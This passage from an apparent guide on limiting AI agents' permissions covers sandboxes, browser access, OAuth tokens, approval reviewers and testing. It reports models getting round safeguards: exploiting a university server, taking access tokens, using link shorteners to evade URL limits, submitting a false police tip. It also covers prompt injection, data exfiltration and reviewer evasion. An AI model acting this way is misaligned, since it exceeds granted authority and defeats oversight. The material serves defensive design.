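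A micro virtual machine would be a sensible addition, because a flaw in the shared kernel could undo every setting above. The agent writes code after reading text from strangers, on a computer that also holds the clerk's files. The virtual machine adds a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for a few sums each morning, but someone has to keep it up to date.

The sandbox can't ensure that the script's answer is correct, so the accounting system should still check each payment against the ledger. The agent could also use Python to disguise ledger entries as harmless text and then send them through the browser, which can reach any website and is signed in to the clerk's accounts.

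## Granting a browser and the user's accounts

With Python in a sandbox, the browser is the invoice agent's most powerful tool, mainly because of the accounts it is signed in to.

When the clerk signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as hers. This is ambient authority again, because the browser also sends the cookie with the agent's requests, so the agent acts with the clerk's rights.

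A browser is also harder for the harness to limit than a tool such as `draft_payment`, whose name and arguments show what a call will do. In a browser, an agent mostly clicks and types, and the website determines the effect. The same kind of click can open an article, buy a printer, publish a comment or report a crime.

The harness could instead check the type of each request the browser sends and block POST requests, which browsers normally use to submit forms, while allowing GET requests, which they normally use to fetch pages. This would block some harmless actions, since many sites also use POST for searches. It would also miss some harmful ones, since some badly built sites change records in response to GET.

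The website usually can't tell whether the clerk or her agent clicked, so it can't apply stricter rules to the agent and will record the click under the clerk's name.

### What Claude did on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it submitted a police tip form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, which mentioned "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

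Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the police couldn't have known that from the form.

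Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on October 7. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Such an instruction is little use if the model can't tell which click submits the form. In another case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

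Anthropic classifies most of the behavior it reported as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a script to run commands on the university's server and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server for data otherwise available only for a fee. A ban on submitting forms wouldn't have covered these queries, because the agent sent them directly to the server.

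Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it was given for the original task. Software outside the agent should then decide whether to allow the new action. Soto distinguishes this from failures to identify a task's scope, which need different controls. The university case seems to be the first kind, since breaking into a server is a different task from using its analysis tool. The police tip looks more like a failure to identify scope, because filling in a form was arguably part of what Anthropic had asked for.

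Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models, and it has briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. Cutting off the internet is a reasonable precaution for tests, but the invoice agent needs access to at least a few websites to do its job.

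### Limits inside the browser

The simplest limit is a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies and saved passwords. The agent's profile starts signed in to nothing, and the clerk adds only the accounts the job requires. The agent then can't use her webmail or her bank, even if it is persuaded to try. A separate profile doesn't limit what the agent can do on the sites where it is signed in.

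It also reduces what the browser's maker could learn. Some AI browsers send screenshots to the maker's servers so that a model can choose the next step. In November 2026, users of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, alleged in a lawsuit that it kept recording the addresses of sites they visited after they had turned this off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

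The company can also list the sites that the agent may open, with a shorter list of those where it may click and type. In December 2025, Google described a version of these two lists for agents in its Chrome browser. A separate check, made without access to untrusted page content, determines whether a new site is relevant enough to the task to add. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It is given a description of the action instead of the page itself, so text on the page can't mislead it directly.

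An agent with only read permission can still leak data by putting it in the addresses it opens. Anthropic limits the length of addresses in some of its tools, partly to block injection attacks, but several Claude models got around these limits by using free link shorteners, which redirect to the full address. Software that enforces a list of sites therefore has to check each link's final destination as well as the address the agent supplies.

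Browsers can also prompt the user to confirm important actions. In Google's design, Chrome does this before an agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. This protects the user only if Chrome detects these actions, which is easier on a large shop's checkout page than on a supplier's homemade website. The safest place for the check is outside the model, in software that holds back a form's contents until someone approves them. The approver should see what the form contains and who will receive it, because a request to approve "click Submit" gives them little to judge.

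### Giving the agent its own access to an account

Many services have an interface for programs, which an agent can use instead of the website. These interfaces often use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without giving it a password. The user signs in on the service's own page and sees what access the program would get. If the user agrees, the service issues the program an access token.

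The access is usually described in scopes, which are short labels such as "read invoices". A scope that says only this covers every invoice in the account. A 2023 extension called rich authorization requests lets a program be more exact. For example, the invoice agent could ask for:

```
type:        invoice
actions:     read
identifier:  2108
```

The service has to support the extension and define what each type of request means, so a company can't rely on finding it everywhere.

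Another standard, token exchange, lets a program trade one token for a narrower one. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock explains how this can also record who is acting for whom. The new token can name the clerk as the person the work is for and the invoice agent as the current actor. If the agent passes the work to another program, a later token can name that program and keep the agent in the record.

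Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The program proves with each request that it holds the key, but the proof covers only the type of request and the address, not the rest of the message or a tool's arguments. Silverlock concludes that the harness must finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly what it checked. Otherwise the agent could get approval to read one invoice and then change the invoice number.

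The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to control access to servers over the web. The protocol doesn't set rules for individual tools or arguments, so the harness or the server must set them. A remote server also has its own access to other systems, which the harness can't inspect or limit.

Microsoft warns that teams often can't say whether an agent is acting under its own identity, its user's or a mixture. The choice matters when the two have different rights. An agent acting only as the user can do everything the user can, while one acting only as itself may show the user records that the user has no right to see. A token that names both the user and the agent lets a service allow only what both may do. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published an early concept paper requesting comments on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. The paper set no requirements.

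### Access for one task: Cloudflare and Microsoft

In Silverlock's Agent Access Model, every run of an agent gets its own limits and its own token, and both expire when the task ends. Someone first writes a template for the type of task. When a run starts, software calculates the most it may do:

limit = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights

The resource's owner can then reduce this access further. Nobody can add access during the run, so work that needs more has to start as a new task.

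The limit can also shrink while the agent works. Silverlock calls this a trust ratchet because the limit can tighten but not loosen. When the agent asks for protected data, the harness receives the data but holds it back. The harness and the network controls then remove any access that is no longer safe under the policy, such as connections to outside companies. The harness gives the agent the data only after every part of the system has confirmed the change.

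Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. At the start, the agent is also allowed to open a support case with the processor, but it loses that permission before it reads the report, because the report is protected data. A memo in one of the ledgers contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, and the harness blocks it. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network blocks the connection.

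The agent can still report its results through a narrow tool with a fixed recipient, like the invoice agent's summary tool. Trusted software stores the totals in a fixed format with no free text, and the agent passes on only a reference to them.

FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier, makes a similar decision by tracking labels on each piece of data. The ratchet is cruder but easier to inspect, because it restricts the whole task whether or not the protected data influences the next call. Silverlock accepts that a broad policy will also block legitimate work, but gives no measurements of how often this happens or how many attacks the design stops.

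Microsoft's guidance has the same aims but differs on when an agent may gain access:

| | Cloudflare's model | Microsoft's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A new token for each task | A lasting identity for the agent, with temporary rights |
| More access during a task | Not allowed; start a new task | Allowed for a limited time, with approval for high-impact actions |
| After reading protected data | Access shrinks automatically | No automatic change; separate roles for reading and writing |
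| Changing the standing rules | Logs suggest changes, which a person approves for future tasks | Regular reviews, and new approval when the work changes |

A company can easily reconcile the first difference by keeping one lasting identity for the invoice agent, with a way to shut it down quickly, and issuing a new token each morning. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task.

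The second is a real disagreement. An agent may ask for more access because of something an attacker wrote, and starting a new task gives it a fresh context without that text. But stopping and restarting is inconvenient, and in tests of PORTICO, coding agents completed far fewer tasks when they couldn't request more access. Cloudflare's rule suits the invoice agent because the agent's steps are much the same every day. Microsoft's rule is more practical for an assistant whose work is hard to predict.

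Neither handles an agent that serves several people at once. Silverlock describes one that works for Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who isn't. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks about the discussion. An answer might reveal the figures, but limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see would make it much less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can build a complete solution today. The invoice company avoids the problem by running the agent only for the clerk.

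### Whose permission counts

A website's operator may object to what an agent does there, even if the company and its clerk have allowed it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly and ignoring repeated requests to stop.

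On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from Amazon's site. The judge found that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even though its customers had. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

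The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

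The court concluded that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" gains access without permission, and the judges read "whoever" to mean people and organisations. They wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". They also relied on the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, since Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users of such agents to prosecution. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for much the same reasons.

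The judges distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The result therefore depends on whose systems contact the website. An agent that contacts websites from a company's data centre might be treated differently, even if it does the same shopping for the same customer. Cooley notes that greater autonomy or more control by the agent's maker could also change the outcome.

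The court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Claims for breach of contract or other civil wrongs remain possible, and a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also doesn't settle whether Perplexity is responsible as a supplier for harm its assistant causes.

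Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose which AI they use. It accuses Amazon of wanting customers to keep seeing its advertisements, which an agent doesn't look at. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which promotes free speech, warned the court that a broad reading of the anti-hacking laws could also catch journalists and researchers who study websites using automated tools and accounts that volunteers share with them.

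Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should act openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Even if that's true, Amazon can't tell Muse's clicks from a customer's.

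The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Amazon's case that agents should identify themselves is strong, because a site that recognises an agent can limit it to reading or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. Its case that sites should be able to block agents is weaker when the agent does only what the customer could do by hand, since a shop could use that power to keep out tools that compare prices. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a site can block an agent once it identifies itself.

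The ruling may also put users at greater legal risk. In a comment below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since the court found that they were the ones gaining access. He worries that websites will add more restrictions to terms of service that few people read, although he sees why the law might respect a clear refusal like Amazon's.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that the trial judge had dismissed parts of the amended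 suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

### The invoice agent visits a supplier's portal

Suppose the supplier behind invoice 2108 now posts its invoices on a web portal instead of emailing them. The agent only needs to download one invoice, but the clerk's account on the portal also lets her order goods and change the company's delivery address.

The company should first read the portal's terms or ask the supplier whether it accepts agents. The clerk's consent isn't enough, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling wouldn't prevent a claim for breach of contract. The supplier has little reason to refuse if it wants its invoices paid.

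If the portal supports OAuth and the extensions described above, the request could work as follows:

1. When the company sets up the agent, the clerk signs in on the portal's own page and agrees to let the agent read invoices. The harness stores the resulting token, and the model never sees it.
2. On Monday at 9:00, the clerk signs in to the company's system and starts the agent with invoices 2107, 2108 and 2109.
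3. The harness exchanges its token for one that can only read invoice 2108 and expires after ten minutes. The new token names the clerk and the agent, and works only with a key that the harness holds.
4. The agent asks for invoice 2108. The harness confirms that the invoice is on Monday's list, fixes the request and sends it with proof that it has the key.
5. The portal checks the token and the proof, then returns the invoice.
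6. The harness records the request.

The log entry might look like this:

```
time:          Monday 9:05
task:          Monday's invoice run
on behalf of:  accounts clerk
actor:         invoice agent
action:        read
resource:      supplier portal, invoice 2108
decision:      allowed
result:        one file received
```

The harness writes this log entry itself, because a misled agent could misreport what it did. If the invoice contains a planted instruction to change the delivery address, the agent may try to follow it. The portal will reject the change because the token is read-only, and the log will show the attempt under both the agent's name and the clerk's.

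Many portals offer only a website. For these, the company can ask the supplier for a second account that can only view invoices. This would be the most useful limit, because the supplier's own software would enforce it. The agent should use that account in a separate browser profile that can open only the portal. If the supplier can't provide such an account, the harness has to block every form except those needed to sign in and find an invoice, and someone has to update those rules whenever the supplier redesigns its site.

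The company can also have the agent download every invoice first, then close the browser before the harness gives the agent any ledger entries. This simple version of Silverlock's ratchet prevents the agent from disguising ledger entries and sending them out through a website. The browser should still be able to open only the portal, because the agent may read the clerk's mail before the browser closes.

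If the supplier does not allow agents at all, the clerk can download the invoice herself and put it in a folder for the agent to read.

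## Choosing who approves an action: people or models

Rules can't settle every action an agent proposes. Suppose the supplier moves its invoices to a website that isn't on the invoice agent's list of permitted sites. The harness could ask the clerk whether the agent may open the site, ask a reviewer model (a separate model call that approves or blocks an action in place of a person), or let the agent go ahead. Most of the evidence on how well these options work comes from coding agents, which offer all three.

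### How carefully people review

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. When people face so many requests that they stop reading them and approve out of habit, security researchers call it approval fatigue. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task.

These figures don't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer model, too, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it looks dangerous. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them a dangerous command.

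Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer model. Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

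| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but the drop is what approval fatigue would produce. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

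The study has several weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. People are probably more careful with their own projects, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the evaluation measured. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

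Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

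Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic usage study, says new users let everything run in about 20% of sessions and that people grant more freedom as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

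### What the approver can see

An approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in real products show only a command on a single line. Users get more information when asked to approve a plan or a file edit, where they can see the changed lines. This difference may partly explain why users reject so many more plans than commands.

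In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested prompts written in everyday language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group reviewed every action themselves. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

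| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model, which refers some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10 |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so referring a doubtful action to a person doesn't mean that the person will stop it. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between the other two settings. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well people are protected.

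These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, though the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Yan's prompts were in plain language and numbered at most 18, and the unrequested actions were of a different kind. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nobody's own money or data was at risk.

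A harness shouldn't treat a person's past approvals as a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. A system that learned from such approvals would turn them into standing permissions.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, on every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which the harness decides what to do with each action:

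1. If one of the user's rules covers the action, the rule usually settles it. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule prompts the user.
2. If the action only reads files or edits a file in the working folder, it normally goes ahead without review. Edits to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
3. The reviewer model decides nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

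Anthropic lets edits in the working folder skip review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.

The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness leaves out the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something. It also leaves out what the tools returned, so an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But without those results, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up.

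Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tools' results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, a second stage reasons through the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

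The hardest part is working out what the user has authorised. By default, the reviewer assumes that the user hasn't authorised anything the agent chose for itself. "Clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. To allow a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, the user has to name the branch. That approval covers one push unless the user extends it to future pushes.

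Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the ban lasts until that person lifts it, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. Unlike a deny rule, though, a limit set this way can be lost. Anthropic warns that the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so one can disappear when the harness shortens a long session to save space.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, no user is available to approve the action, so it stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

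### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, the reviewer model in Codex, has a narrower job. *Auto-review* explains that the model considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include requests to run a command outside the sandbox, make a blocked network connection, edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
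|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reads, edits in the working folder and calls that a rule settles | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| Agent's explanations | Left out | Visible messages included, private reasoning left out |
| Results from tools | Left out | Relevant ones included |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

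Codex's reviewer can use a tool's results to check where a value came from, and can look at files if it needs more context. But this access means that text an attacker wrote may reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Neither company has published a test that isolates this difference, so it is hard to say which choice is safer.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The attempt goes through Auto-review again, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

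In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. The sample doesn't show how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous, or whether any of the 713 approved ones were.

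OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as transferring data the user hadn't meant to share. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional actions it allowed weren't serious enough to block.

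Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review ever to provide firm guarantees, and their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also say that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look innocent, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

### What the error rates mean in practice

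Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. How useful the reviewer is depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous.

Nobody has published a reliable base rate, so suppose that 10 out of 10,000 reviewed calls are dangerous. The reviewer stops 83% of the ten, which is about eight, and about two get through. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40 harmless calls. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

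| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Stopped | Missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

With ten dangerous calls, five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless call in 250. If every block went straight to the user, they would soon learn that most are wrong and start overriding them, which is another form of approval fatigue. This is a good reason to let the agent look for another route first, as both products do.

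On its own, the first stage of review missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. In the example, it would stop nine of the ten dangerous calls and block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would avoid about 800 of those wrong blocks but let roughly one more dangerous call through.

The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%, so the reviewer might miss anywhere from one to three of the ten dangerous calls. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer in that test was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

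A person as attentive as the average tester would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten dangerous calls. Auto mode would stop about nine if it performed as well as it did on the testers' commands. It missed more of the overeager actions, probably because they tend to look like reasonable attempts to solve a problem, while the testers' commands were obviously dangerous.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

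In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force push. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

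Vague requests are common in ordinary work, so this is a serious weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions in a test built around such requests, partly because agents made some changes by editing project files, and those edits skip review.

A second objection is that users lose control over the decision. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often a reviewer model that users could barely influence. They think companies have neglected research on permission systems that enforce fixed rules with fewer prompts.

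Claude Code lets users and administrators give the reviewer instructions in plain language, including a list of actions to block even if the user asks for them. But the reviewer has to interpret those instructions, and Anthropic advises using an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The main question is whether to compare a reviewer model with a careful person or a typical one. The evidence favours the model over a programmer who would otherwise approve hundreds of commands a day, but there is much less evidence about a person who makes three important decisions a day and has time to think about each one.

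Letting actions run without approval makes sense when something else limits the damage. Anthropic recommends turning off Claude Code's checks only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

### Decisions that suit a person

People should decide when a mistake would be hard or impossible to reverse, if such decisions are rare enough to get their full attention. Plans are often suited to human approval, because each task has only one and the user knows the task's purpose better than any model does. However, approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the harness still has to check each step.

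*Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a software team's system in which a person approves one exact version of the plan, then one exact version of the code for testing, and finally the release to customers. Agents do most of the work in between, but they may not change payment or permission logic, write to live data or carry out destructive clean-ups on their own. Because each approval applies to an exact version, an agent can't get approval for one thing and then do another.

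*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes the same precaution for single actions. Each approval covers a specific effect, such as paying a given sum to a given account. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

The approver also needs context, because a request that looks harmless on its own can complete a harmful series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen for such cases that shows the action's details, the applicable policy, the earlier steps that led to the action, and their combined consequence.

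### Who approves the invoice agent's payments

The invoice company's existing rules already settle most of the agent's actions, so it can divide up the rest like this:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run a calculation in the Python sandbox | Nobody | It can't change anything outside the sandbox |
| Draft a payment for one of the morning's invoices | The harness, using fixed rules | The manager can still cancel it |
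| Open a website that isn't on the list | The clerk | It happens rarely, and she can ask the supplier |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The clerk, after phoning the supplier | The request may come from a thief |
| Release a payment | The finance manager | The money may be impossible to recover |

The clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company already has, because a thief could put a false one on the invoice.

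No row needs a reviewer model, because the exceptions are rare enough for people to handle. A general assistant that proposes hundreds of unpredictable actions a day would need one. The company could still have a model look for suspicious payments before the manager sees them, but a model's approval shouldn't be enough to release money.

To stop the bank-details fraud, the manager's approval screen has to show where the money is going as well as the amounts. Suppose a forged letter persuaded the clerk to change a supplier's account on Friday, and she skipped the phone call. On Monday, the screen for invoice 2108 might show:

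```
Invoice 2108:        $1,840
Ledger:              $1,840
Pay to:              account ending 4471
Account changed:     Friday, by the accounts clerk
Confirmed by phone:  no
```

The amounts match, but the last two lines give the manager a reason to stop the payment. These facts should come straight from the accounting system, not from the agent's summary.

The accounting system should also require the manager's own login to release a payment. If the agent ran on Claude Code, the company could instead give it a tool for releasing payments and mark it as requiring user interaction, so that no mode could approve it automatically. But the approval request would go to whoever is running the session, in this case the clerk, so no second person would check her work.

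With three payments a morning, the manager has time to read each screen. If there were 300, the manager would probably start approving them as quickly as the testers approved commands. The company could then let the accounting system release small payments that match the ledger and go to an account that hasn't changed for months. The manager would review only large payments and payments to new suppliers or recently changed accounts.

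## Testing whether the permissions hold

The invoice company now has narrow tools, a token for each morning's run, a sandbox, a restricted browser and people to approve the exceptions. Before it lets the agent handle real money, it needs to check that these limits work together.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Harmful calls that get through | Attempts that take effect, such as a payment to the wrong account |
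| Useful tasks completed | Invoices the agent handles correctly, with and without an attack in the mail |
| Harmless calls blocked | Legitimate calls that a rule or an approver refuses |
| Unused permissions | Permissions that no run has needed in the past three months |
| Time to revoke | Minutes from the decision to withdraw access until the last service refuses the agent |

No single measure is enough. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that detects injected text. With GPT-4o, the filter cut successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also cut completed tasks from 83.0% to 41.5%.

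An agent can also look safe because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request was unclear. To measure its resistance to attacks, the researchers then told it that it had enough information to act.

A completed task doesn't rule out harm either. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that one run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. For example, the invoice agent could draft all three of Monday's payments correctly and still leak the ledger.

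When dangerous calls are rare, most denials can be mistakes, so someone also has to read a sample of the blocked calls to check whether they should have been blocked. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode, and takes this as evidence that auto mode's reviewer works without slowing legitimate tasks, but that percentage doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

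### Reading a test with no failures

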